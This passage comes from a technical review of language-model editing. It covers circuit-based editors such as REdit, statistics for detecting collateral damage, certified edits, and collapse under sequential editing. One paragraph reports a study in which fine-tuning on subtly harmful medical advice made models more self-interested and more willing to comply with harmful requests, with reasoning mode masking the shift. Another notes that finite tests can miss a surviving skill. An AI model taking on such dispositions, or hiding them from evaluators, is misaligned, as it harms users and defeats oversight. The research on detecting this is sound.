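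3. **Protection.** A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on questions it already answers correctly. REdit also removes half of the part of each update that would directly change the loss on the questions in the comparison.
4. **Editing.** An ordinary LoRA edit follows.

A whole circuit is hard to train directly because an edge is either in it or not. REdit therefore trains the EAP weights, which vary smoothly. It scales each list of weights to length 1, which gives $\tilde w$, and minimises

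$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_{i^+})}{\exp(\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_{i^+}) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \exp(\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_j)},$$

where $i^+$ is another group of instances of the same pattern and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains groups from other patterns. If the similarity is 0.8 within the pattern and 0.6 with one other pattern, the loss is about 0.60. Reducing the second similarity to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.40.

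The table compares REdit with two ordinary editors on Qwen2.5-3B. All figures are percentages, and the last column is derived from the generality scores, as before.

| Level | Method | Generality | Locality | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 8 |
| 1 | AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 18 |
| 1 | REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 34 |
| 3 | LoRA | 50.1 | 92.3 | 9 |
| 3 | AlphaEdit | 54.2 | 92.2 | 17 |
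| 3 | REdit | 55.0 | 94.4 | 18 |

At level 1, REdit removed about a third of the errors and did the least damage to other patterns. At level 3, its generality was only 0.8 points above AlphaEdit's, less than the reported spread of 1.6 points, and ROME's locality (94.6%) was slightly higher than REdit's. On the date questions, REdit's generality was 57.6%, compared with 44.2% for plain LoRA. When Lei and colleagues reshaped the circuits using only some of the patterns, generality and locality still improved on the patterns they had left out.

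### Did the separation cause the gains?

These results make REdit a promising editor, but they don't establish that it works by separating circuits. Lei and colleagues show that circuits for different patterns were further apart after reshaping, but they calculated the distances from EAP weights, which the training had pushed apart. EAP weights depend on gradients, so the model could become more or less sensitive to an edge near the training questions without changing the route its computation takes. Actual activation patching on the supposedly separated edges would be a more independent check.

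After reshaping, edits also interfered less with other patterns and had more effect within their own. This is better evidence because the contrastive loss does not directly train those changes in accuracy, though other effects of the extra training might have produced them.

Reshaping improved accuracy at all three levels before any edit, most of all at level 1, so the proper baseline for REdit's edit is the reshaped but unedited model. If reshaping alone raised level 1 accuracy from 60.7% to 66.7%, for example, the edit would account for 7.4 of REdit's 13.4-point gain. A locality test that counts how many of the reshaped model's correct answers survive the edit will miss any answers lost during reshaping.

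Lei and colleagues suggest that reshaping suppresses noisy circuits. A simpler explanation is that REdit learns from more right answers. The EAP weights come from the log-probability of the right answer, and the protection penalty needs a set of questions the model answers correctly. A plain LoRA edit uses only one question. A fairer comparison would first give the LoRA model ordinary training on the same questions.

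Removing parts of REdit one at a time doesn't show whether separating the circuits explains its scores. At level 1, leaving out the meta-learning or either form of protection lowered generality by about one point and locality by four or five. At level 3, REdit without the protection of updates reached a generality of 50.9%, hardly more than plain LoRA. None of the reported variants leaves out the contrastive loss, which is supposed to separate the circuits. A useful control would keep the whole procedure but shuffle which questions count as the same pattern. If the scores stayed just as high, the separation could not be the reason for them.

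### How specific is a circuit to its task?

Both the law and REdit assume that a circuit describes how a model handles one specific pattern. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this assumption in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with six tasks, from addition to school science questions. When they built circuits out of whole attention heads and MLPs, most of the same components recurred across examples of a task. But the circuits, though important to their tasks, were not specific to them, since switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than switching off another task's circuit.

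Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to each task, with a difference of 29.4 points, but less consistent across examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single example. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the coarser circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. These shared components probably do general work that every task needs.

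This doesn't refute the correlation that Lei and colleagues found. They compared weighted edges, which describe a circuit in more detail than a list of components does. Circuitry that every pattern uses would also add about the same overlap to every pair, so it could not explain why some pairs interfere more than others. But this shared circuitry does make a raw overlap such as 78% hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between unrelated tasks.

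Different tools also find different circuits, which is a more direct worry. Li and Subramani found circuits with a refined version of EAP and with relevance patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that the refined EAP found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A correlation between circuit distance and interference would be more convincing if it held when the circuits were found with a different method.

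Averaging over instances can also cause problems. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of the same task, for example by using active or passive sentences, and found a circuit for each. They compared 136 pairs of variants. Each circuit also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in seven, neither did. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways and 0.55 for pairs that worked one way, so overlap did not distinguish interchangeable circuits from those that worked in only one direction.

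They also showed that a dataset mixing two tasks can yield a single circuit that works well on both because it combines components from each task's circuit. Something similar could happen with a reasoning pattern if the model handles abstract and medical instances differently. The average circuit would then contain both mechanisms, and its distance from another pattern's circuit would depend on the mix of instances. A tester can check whether this matters by finding a separate circuit for each subject area within each pattern, then comparing the distances between circuits for the same pattern with the distances between circuits for different patterns.

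The usual check on a circuit may not catch such errors. It replaces the signals outside the circuit and scores how closely the output still matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same discovery method. For four tasks in ordinary language models, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new questions in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method (15.9% for EAP).

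Geng and colleagues trace the problem to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases. The practical effect was often small, since the preferred EAP circuits were worse by an average of 1.8 points. They also judged the circuits' answers with replaced signals, so their own standard is subject to the same distortion. Still, a high recovery score does not by itself establish that a distance compares the right circuits.

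### Finding a fact and changing it

Older evidence from fact editing casts doubt on the related idea that the best place to edit something is where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt to lower the probability of the answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of that probability returns. They edited each fact at several layers and tested whether edits worked better where tracing had located the fact.

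Tracing results did little to predict whether an edit would succeed. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. But they also tested other editors and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing still added at most 3.2% to the explained variance. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in other layers.

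Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that mattered most for recall were also the best to edit (correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) extends the question from facts to the mistakes of AI agents. In five model families, the researchers trained either all the layers (15 million parameters for Qwen) or only those identified by causal tests (3.3 million). They conclude that localised editing is "neither miracle nor mirage". They also proposed two rules for predicting when it would be worthwhile and tested them on further model families, but both failed.

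### Predicting success and predicting harm

Hase and colleagues could be right that location hardly predicts an edit's success, and Lei and colleagues could also be right that shared circuits help predict interference. Changes in many different places can make the model give the new answer, which is all an edit needs to succeed, but the edit does harm if other tasks use the parts it changed. For example, an edit to layer 6 might override a fact that tracing finds in layer 16 and still disturb everything else that depends on layer 6.

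If so, the distance between two patterns' circuits is only an indirect guide to harm, which depends more on how the changed weights affect the other pattern's computation. Fine-tuning can change many layers, and its changes may roughly follow the circuit of the pattern being edited. ROME changes a layer chosen in advance, regardless of the circuit. The correlation between circuit distance and harm should then be weaker for ROME than for fine-tuning. Testers could check this using the same patterns and distances.

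However, counting the weights that two tasks change is not enough to predict harm. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examined models trained with reinforcement learning on several domains in turn. Training on different domains changed largely different neurons, but the models often used the same neurons when answering questions from those domains. Mathematics and question answering had the greatest overlap in active neurons (0.515), and later training on question answering reduced mathematics performance more than training on the other domains did.

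For facts, the similarity of the inputs seems to matter, as the rank-one formula suggests. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared four kinds of subjects for new facts. The more their keys overlapped with those of facts already in the model, the more the model forgot, and this order could be seen before training. When the subjects were random identifiers, the model lost at most four points after learning a million new facts. The researchers present their account as a way to predict the order of the harms, not their exact size. It is sensible to read the Circuit-Interference Law the same way.

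Overlap still can't distinguish help from harm, but gradients can. If $g$ is the change that a small edit makes to the weights, the loss on another pattern $j$ changes by about

$$L_j(\theta + g) - L_j(\theta) \approx \langle \nabla L_j(\theta), g \rangle.$$

Suppose the gradient for pattern $j$ is (2, −1). A change of (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by about 0.1, and a change of (−0.1, −0.1) lowers it by about 0.1. Both edits change the same weights by the same amount, so any measure of overlap would score them the same. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proposes this quantity for text because inputs from different domains overlapped heavily whether or not learning one domain conflicted with another. The approximation is accurate only for small edits, and a higher loss doesn't necessarily change any answers.

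To test any such predictor fairly, a tester would rank the other patterns by expected harm before the edit, then compare the ranking with the actual gains and losses. The test also needs a simple baseline, because almost any edit will change the model's answers on patterns where it is barely more confident in the right answer than in a wrong one. The tester can estimate this fragility from edits to unrelated patterns, then check whether adding circuit distance or gradients improves the prediction.

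## How is damage to unrelated abilities measured?

Shared circuits can suggest where an edit might do harm, but the tester still has to compare the model before and after the edit. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, distinguishes two ways to do this. Capability metrics, such as accuracy, score each model separately. Distance metrics compare the outputs of the two models, whether or not those outputs are right. The table covers both kinds:

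| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on broad benchmarks | A large loss across many subjects | Small losses, losses in a single skill, and losses cancelled by gains |
| Share of individual answers kept | Spoiled answers, even if the edit repaired as many others | A right answer that is now only just ahead of a wrong one |
| Divergence between output distributions | Shifts in probability too small to change an answer | Whether the answers got better or worse |
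| Tasks chosen because they use the edited components | Damage in the places where it is most likely | Damage anywhere else |

Broad benchmarks make damage to a narrow ability hard to detect. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy on one kind of inference by 10 points, and that inference makes up 1% of a benchmark. The overall score falls by 0.1 points, too little to notice. On 1,000 questions that all require the inference, the model would get about 100 more wrong.

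Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found such a concentrated change after fine-tuning two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score over all the test questions would not have shown this. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of the training advice grew, but with reasoning on they showed no shift, even when that share reached three quarters. Reasoning could hide damage from an edit in the same way, so a reasoning model is worth testing in both settings.

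### Shifts in probability

The usual measure of distance between output distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both models read the same text, and the tester compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, $q_t(v)$ is the edited model's probability, and $T$ is the number of positions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical models have a divergence of 0.

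A larger divergence doesn't always mean more changed answers. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of True, False and N/A from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The divergence is about 0.023 nats, but the answer is still True. On another question, the probabilities go from 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 to 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11. The divergence is only about 0.0002 nats, but the answer changes to False.

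Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is easier to relate to answers than KL divergence is. It is 0.10 for the first question and 0.01 for the second. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap in probability between the original model's two leading tokens. Half the gap is 0.15 for the first question, so a total variation of 0.10 could not change its top token. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, the share of top tokens that changed was typically about equal to the average total variation. For a given KL divergence, that share varied about fourfold between models and texts, so KL figures from different test texts are hard to compare. Felicio warns that these relationships may not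 hold for fine-tuning, and the same may be true of edits, because an edit pushes the model in a chosen direction.

Neither divergence nor the share of changed tokens shows whether an edit harmed or improved the model. In one of Felicio's comparisons, two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B produced the same divergence on school maths problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Divergence is best used as a warning that the model's outputs have changed, and the tester can then check those outputs against correct answers.

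### Why 1,000 questions cannot show a loss of half a point

A loss of half a point may seem too small to matter, but it could become serious if it recurs over many edits. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly before an edit and 695 afterwards. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random sample from a much larger set. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is then

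$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 1.45 \text{ points}.$$

If we treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or 2.05 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 4 points on either side of the observed loss. At the usual 5% significance level, a real loss must be $(1.96 + 0.84) \times 2.05 \approx 5.7$ points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

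Both models answered the same questions, however, so a paired comparison is possible. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that questions both models get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. If $d$ is the share of answers that changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Suppose the edit made 25 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Then $d$ is 4.5%, the standard error is 0.67 points, and the smallest loss the test would usually detect is 1.9 points, a third of what it would be without pairing.

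That is still not enough to detect a half-point loss on 1,000 questions. If the edit spoiled 25 answers and repaired 20, the split would be about as surprising as 25 heads in 45 tosses of a fair coin. Even if it spoiled five answers and repaired none, the result would not be significant at the 5% level, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time. No combination of changed answers can therefore make a half-point loss statistically significant. If 4.5% of answers changed, as in the 25-to-20 split, the tester would need about 14,000 questions to detect the loss, or about 130,000 without pairing.

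If the model always answers a given question in the same way, the five lost answers are a real effect of the edit. It is still uncertain whether the edit would also lower accuracy on other questions of the same kind.

A model that samples its answers at random will score differently from one run to the next, even if it hasn't been edited. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this sampling noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. For one-word answers such as "True", Miller recommends scoring the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the sampling noise. Kaplan compares two samples from the same unedited model to see how large a difference noise alone produces.

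A test with related questions is less precise than one with the same number of independent questions. In one of Miller's examples, many questions were about the same passages, and accounting for this tripled the standard error, so 1,000 such questions gave only about as much precision as 110 independent ones. The instances of a ContextHub template are also related, so an edit may well make the model fail many of them at once. Adding new templates would therefore improve precision more than adding instances of existing ones.

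When a test finds no significant loss, the report should include how large a loss the test could have missed. In the paired example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so we can rule out a loss of more than about 2 points. Reporting that limit is more useful than reporting that the edit did no harm.

### Comparing editors at equal strength

A weak edit can look harmless because it changes little. This may explain part of ROME's high locality in the experiments by Lei and colleagues, where the method often failed even on the questions used for the edits.

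To compare damage fairly, the tester first matches the editors' efficacy by adjusting the strength of each until all have the same intended effect, then compares the damage. Suppose editor A removes 30% of the errors on a reasoning pattern and spoils 6% of the right answers elsewhere, while editor B removes 10% and spoils 2%. Editor B does less damage at these settings, but if it spoils 9% when strengthened to remove 30% of the errors, A is the better editor.

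To compare the damage done by reasoning-level editors, the tester should set each editor's strength so that all of them remove the same share of errors on new instances. Matching them on edit success would favour an editor that memorised its training question, because it could get a perfect score with a very small change. If an editor can't reach the chosen share at any strength, the tester should report that instead of comparing it at a lower share.

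### Edits in transformers built to be readable

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) measured off-target divergence at matched efficacy in a 12-layer model designed to be easier to interpret. Each MLP unit combines two values between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$, which represent how strongly the unit detects two features. Some units compute $A \times B$, which is high only if both features are present. Others compute $A \times (1 - B)$, which is high if the first is present without the second. Training pushed these values towards 0 or 1, so many units were either clearly on or clearly off, which Oskin calls crisp firing.

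Each edit made one token, $T$, more likely wherever a chosen unit fired. To do this, Oskin added a multiple $\beta$ of the token's embedding $E_T$ to the vector that the unit writes into the residual stream. Oskin tuned $\beta$ for each unit until the edits had equal effects where the units fired, then measured the KL divergence from the original model at positions where the units did not fire.

Across 294 units, those that were more often close to fully on or off tended to have lower off-target divergence (rank correlation −0.56). The median divergence was 0.000045 nats for units that were within 0.1 of fully on or off at least 90% of the time. It was 0.017 nats, about 370 times as much, for units that were that close less than half the time.

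The arithmetic of the edit helps explain this. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$\beta \, a(x) \, E_T.$$

When the unit is completely off, $a(x)$ is 0 and the edit changes nothing at that position, although attention can still bring in changes from other positions. A diffuse unit is rarely completely off, so after the edit it adds a little of the new token almost everywhere. We should therefore expect roughly this kind of correlation, and the experiment is mainly useful for measuring its size.

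Crispness alone may not explain the factor of 370, because the diffuse, leaky units were mostly in the first layer, while the crisp ones were deeper. A change in the first layer passes through all the later ones and has more chances to spread, so depth could account for part of the difference. Comparing crisp and diffuse units within the same layer would separate the effect of crispness from that of depth.

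Oskin also compared the readable model with a conventional one of the same size. When edits to the two models were equally effective, those to the readable model leaked 184 times less in layers 6 to 8 and 52 times less in layers 9 to 11, but only 1.4 times less in the first three layers. When the measurement included the positions where the units did fire, the difference shrank to 0.019 nats for the readable model against 0.026 for the conventional one. The readable model confined the change to the intended positions but hardly reduced its total size. These results come from a single training run of a model with 125 million parameters.

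### Does this carry over to ordinary models?

One measure is how much an edit changes tokens it wasn't meant to affect. By this measure, amplifying a single component seems to do little damage, at least for simple associations between words. For *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin trained a conventional model with the same architecture as GPT-2 Small and made 360 such edits. When Oskin quadrupled the strength of the edits, their effect on the intended tokens grew about sixfold, while the tokens associated with other edited components hardly moved.

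In a second experiment, Oskin taught the model to predict an arbitrary word after an arbitrary trigger word by rewriting a single MLP unit that was normally almost inactive. The new word rose from rank 578 to rank 1 after the trigger. Elsewhere it stayed at about rank 780, and the model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.25%. Oskin compared this edit with a simplified version of the rank-one update that ROME uses. When both methods were just strong enough to bring the new word into the top ten, the single-unit edit raised the loss by 0.0016 nats and the rank-one update raised it by 0.0681 nats.

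Both papers suggest that an edit does little damage if the component it changes is inactive on other inputs. The factor of 370 applies only to the first paper, because the second measured loss and word ranks instead of off-target divergence.

It is less clear whether an edit to a rule of inference could use such a component. The component would have to be active whenever a problem called for that inference, whatever the subject, and inactive otherwise, which makes it much harder to find than a unit that responds to one trigger word. There is reason to doubt that one exists, because different tasks use heavily overlapping components, as described in the previous section.

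### Certified edits

Every test so far uses a finite set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) instead proves that an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a continuous region.

Their simplest networks have one hidden layer and a separate output for each skill, which counts as present when its output is above zero. The output for skill $B$ is

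$$f_B(x) = b_B + \sum_j W_{Bj} \max(0, h_j(x)),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the input to hidden neuron $j$ and $W_{Bj}$ is the weight from that neuron to the output. Suppose an edit to skill $A$ changes only neurons for which $W_{Bj} = 0$. Every term in the sum for $B$ then stays the same for every $x$, so the edit does no damage at all to $B$. If the weight were merely small, the change would be small too, but it would no longer be zero.

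This argument fails with more layers, because a changed neuron can affect later neurons that skill $B$ does use. Uddin and colleagues could still prove that an edit to a tiny transformer preserved $B$ on every input sequence, but the model's tolerance for noise in the inputs fell. The maximum noise in each embedding coordinate for which they could guarantee the skill dropped from 0.034 to 0.013.

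They also prove that no fixed procedure that tests finitely many inputs can certify that a skill is gone. Any finite set of test points leaves gaps, and three neurons can produce a narrow spike inside a gap and nothing elsewhere. One network they built passed 40,401 tests even though the skill survived. Ordinary training produced similar failures in three of 160 small networks. The same construction could hide damage to a skill that an edit was supposed to preserve.

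Such pockets matter more for removing a dangerous skill than for estimating average damage. In the three trained networks, none of two million random inputs hit a pocket, so its share of the inputs is below about 1.5 in a million, with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, if an edit spoils none of 1,000 randomly chosen answers, the true share of spoiled answers is probably below 0.3%.

These proofs are far from covering a large language model. The largest transformer in the study has two layers with vectors of 64 numbers, and the exact method ran out of time even on smaller models. For the largest model, the guarantee covers only slight noise around each input's embeddings, and replacing one token with another moves the embedding at least 324 times as far as that noise can.

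A proof also needs an exact definition of the skill, which Uddin and colleagues acknowledge is an obstacle. They use skills such as adding two numbers, but "gives dangerous advice" has no exact definition. Skills in propositional logic are easier to define exactly because a program can work out the right answer to any instance of a template. The main barrier to a proof about an edited rule of inference is the size of the model.

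### Which changes count as damage?

Editing a rule should also change the conclusions that depend on it. If a model learns to infer "the boiler did not break" where it used to answer "N/A", its answers to longer problems that need this step should change too. Counting every changed answer as damage would therefore give the best score to an edit that affected nothing beyond its own template.

The locality score of Lei and colleagues mostly avoids this problem because it ignores answers that were wrong before the edit, which are the ones a corrected inference should change. But a model can reach a right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and fixing only one of them makes the answer wrong. The locality score would count this as damage, even though the edit worked as intended.

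Many experiments use edits that teach a false fact or formula, and test problems that depend on it then need new labels. After an edit that changes the geometric mean to √(a + b), the answer to a problem that uses the geometric mean should change even if it was right before. An edit that teaches a false rule of inference would leave no definite set of entailed changes to test, because in classical logic, accepting a single invalid pattern in full generality allows every statement to be derived. It makes more sense to test edits that correct an inference.

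The tester can separate the two kinds of change by writing a simple solver that applies one rule of inference at a time, then running it with and without the edited rule. If the solver reaches the right answer only with the rule, a change in the model's answer to that question counts as entailed. If the solver reaches the right answer both times, a model that answered correctly before the edit should still do so afterward. The tester should sort the questions before making the edit, since they may otherwise be tempted to dismiss any unwelcome change as entailed.

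Divergence needs a similar correction, because it counts entailed shifts as distance from the original model. One of Oskin's experiments suggests how. Oskin tested an edit meant to make the model continue as if France had come up by comparing the edited model with the unedited model after a real mention of France. The edit reduced the divergence from this reference from 0.77 to 0.45 nats. For a reasoning-level edit, the reference could be the unedited model with the correct rule stated in its prompt. This works only if the unedited model can follow the stated rule, so the tester has to check that first.

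### A test set in rings

The tester can arrange the questions in rings around the edited inference. Here, the edit again corrects the mountain pattern (if "A or B" implies C, and C is false, then B is false). The example questions in the first four rings share the premise "If it snowed or the boiler broke, the school closed."

| Ring | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New instances | The school did not close. Did the boiler break? (False) | Wrong answers become right |
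| 2. Entailed conclusions | The school did not close. If the boiler did not break, the classrooms were warm. Were they warm? (True) | Wrong answers become right |
| 3. Near-misses | The school closed. Did the boiler break? (N/A) | Right answers stay right |
| 4. Other patterns | It snowed. Did the school close? (True) | Right answers stay right |
| 5. Recall without inference | The school did not close. Did the school close? (False) | Right answers stay right |
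| 6. Other kinds of reasoning | School maths, dates, computer code | Right answers stay right |
| 7. Ordinary text | The next word in an encyclopedia article | Divergence stays close to zero |

Each ring needs its own score. For rings 3 to 6, the tester also counts the answers that changed from right to wrong separately from those that changed from wrong to right. If about 5% of the answers in a ring change, 1,000 independent questions are enough to detect a net loss of 2 percentage points four times out of five. The tester can also add tasks that share many components with the edited pattern, and report their results separately because they are chosen as the worst case.

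The scores also need controls. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing features inside models, lists null edits and matched-magnitude controls among the checks on an intervention. Here, a null edit could mean running the editor on a question the model already answers correctly and confidently. A matched-magnitude control would change the same weights by the same amount in a random direction. If the random change spoils as many outer-ring answers as the real edit, the damage there probably comes from the size of the change and has little to do with the rule.

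The tester can check that the test set works by damaging copies of the model on purpose, for example by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the weights. This borrows Kaplan's idea of known doses. The smallest dose that lowers a ring's score shows how sensitive that ring is. If a ring's score stays the same even when the model is visibly impaired, a perfect score there after an edit is only weak evidence that the edit did no damage.

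## What happens when many edits are made in turn?

Sequential editing applies each edit to weights that earlier edits have already changed, and it can ruin a model that passed every test after a single edit. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from edits to facts. Lei and colleagues edit reasoning patterns, but they start each edit from the same weights, so their scores don't measure the effect of several edits in turn.

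A loss too small to notice after one edit can add up over many. If each edit spoils 0.05% of the model's correct answers, independently of the other edits, only $0.9995^{1000}$, or about 61%, of those answers would remain correct after 1,000 edits. REdit's locality at level 1 is 94.3%, and at that rate about 56% would remain correct after ten edits.

Real edits are not independent, so their combined damage can be smaller or larger than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. Ten edits do no more harm than one if they all spoil the same few answers, but the loss speeds up if each edit leaves the model more vulnerable to the next. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the loss sped up when they made 2,000 MEMIT edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. The model's recall of the edits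 and its scores on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, held steady at first, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. A constant rate of loss can't produce that curve, because a model that kept 95% of its ability through the first 1,000 edits would keep about 90% through 2,000.

### A feedback loop in the weights

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write every new fact into the same few MLP matrices. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, worked out what this does to the size of one such matrix. Before edit $n$, the matrix $W_{n-1}$ turns the key $k$ into an old value $v_{\text{old}}$, and the editor wants a new value $v_{\text{new}}$. In the simplest version of the method, the edit changes the squared norm of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) as follows:

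$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

If a matrix has a squared norm of 100, the key has length 1, and the old and new values have lengths 2 and 3, the edit raises the squared norm to 100 + 9 − 4 = 105. The next edit starts from this larger matrix. In Llama-3 and GPT-J, the squared lengths of both values rose roughly in proportion to the matrix's squared norm, and the squared length of the new values rose faster. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm by a factor slightly above 1. With a factor of 1.001, the squared norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 148 times after 5,000.

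The proposed remedy, norm anchoring, rescales every new value to a fixed length, measured from trial edits on the original model. The old values that edits remove still grow with the matrix, so the matrix's norm eventually stops growing. In the example, the old value's squared length is 4% of the matrix's squared norm. If every new value has length 3, each edit adds 9 to the squared norm and removes 4% of it, so the squared norm levels off at 225, where the two amounts are equal.

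A matrix with a large norm does harm because its outputs outweigh those of other layers. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, call this "importance hacking". After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the norms of the edited matrices had grown more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. Holmov and colleagues similarly found that even one ROME edit makes the edited layer contribute far more than usual to the answer.

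How fast do the norms grow? In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, the answer depends on how the editor treats earlier edits. They prove three upper bounds:

| Type of editor | Bound on the growth of the norm | Change in the bound from 1,000 to 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits, like MEMIT | Proportional to the number of edits | Ten times as large |
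| Protects the keys of earlier edits, like AlphaEdit | Proportional to 1 + the logarithm of that number | About 30% larger |
| Matches one batch edit | Constant | None |

The proofs of linear growth assume that the gap between the wanted value and the original one never exceeds a fixed limit. The feedback loop breaks that assumption, so the proofs don't contradict the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues found. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can grow with the weights near collapse.

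A matrix's norm doesn't grow at a steady exponential rate throughout a run either. Zhang and colleagues measured the norm of one GPT-J matrix, which rose 53-fold, from 106 to 5,590, in the first 2,000 MEMIT edits, but less than fourfold over the next 8,000.

### Which directions carry the damage?

Two matrices of the same size can behave very differently, so the norm can't be the whole explanation. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts,

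$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each part turns one input direction $v_i$ into one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt LLaMA3's MLP matrices from only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model recovered about 63% of its GLUE performance. Noise of a fixed size did most harm along the strongest directions and very little along the weakest. Over the 20 rounds of MEMIT edits, the strongest directions turned until they were almost at right angles to the original ones.

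The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Performance began falling at round 10, but Zhang and colleagues' overall measure of similarity between the old and new dominant parts dropped sharply only after about round 15. Individual directions turned more gradually, so they may have contributed to the earlier decline.

Their intervention, REVIVE, provides stronger evidence. It removes from each update every component that involves a dominant input or output direction. After 10,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, LLaMA3 gave 83.5% of the new answers with MEMIT and REVIVE, compared with 0.1% with MEMIT alone. But REVIVE also kept the norm of the GPT-J matrix at 163 instead of 20,947, so it may have worked by limiting the norm. Removing an equally large part of each update along random directions would help separate the two explanations.

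Ren and colleagues locate the weakness elsewhere, in directions along which a model's hidden states normally vary very little. They measure the relative change along direction $k$ as

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the change that the edit causes, $\sigma_k$ is now a singular value of the hidden states, and $n$ is the number of sample inputs. A change of 0.01 is small where the states typically vary by 1, but it is ten times the normal signal where they vary by 0.001. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

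Larger relative changes went with worse recall of the edits for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but not reliably for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Both quantities tend to change as edits accumulate, so they could correlate within a run even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues say that a large relative change is a structural risk but doesn't directly imply failure.

Zhang and colleagues' account concerns the weights and Ren and colleagues' concerns the hidden states, so they could both be right. Zhang and colleagues tested whether disturbing the directions in their account harms the model. The same test of Ren and colleagues' account would disturb the hidden states along only the weak directions and measure how much accuracy drops.

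### The long runs

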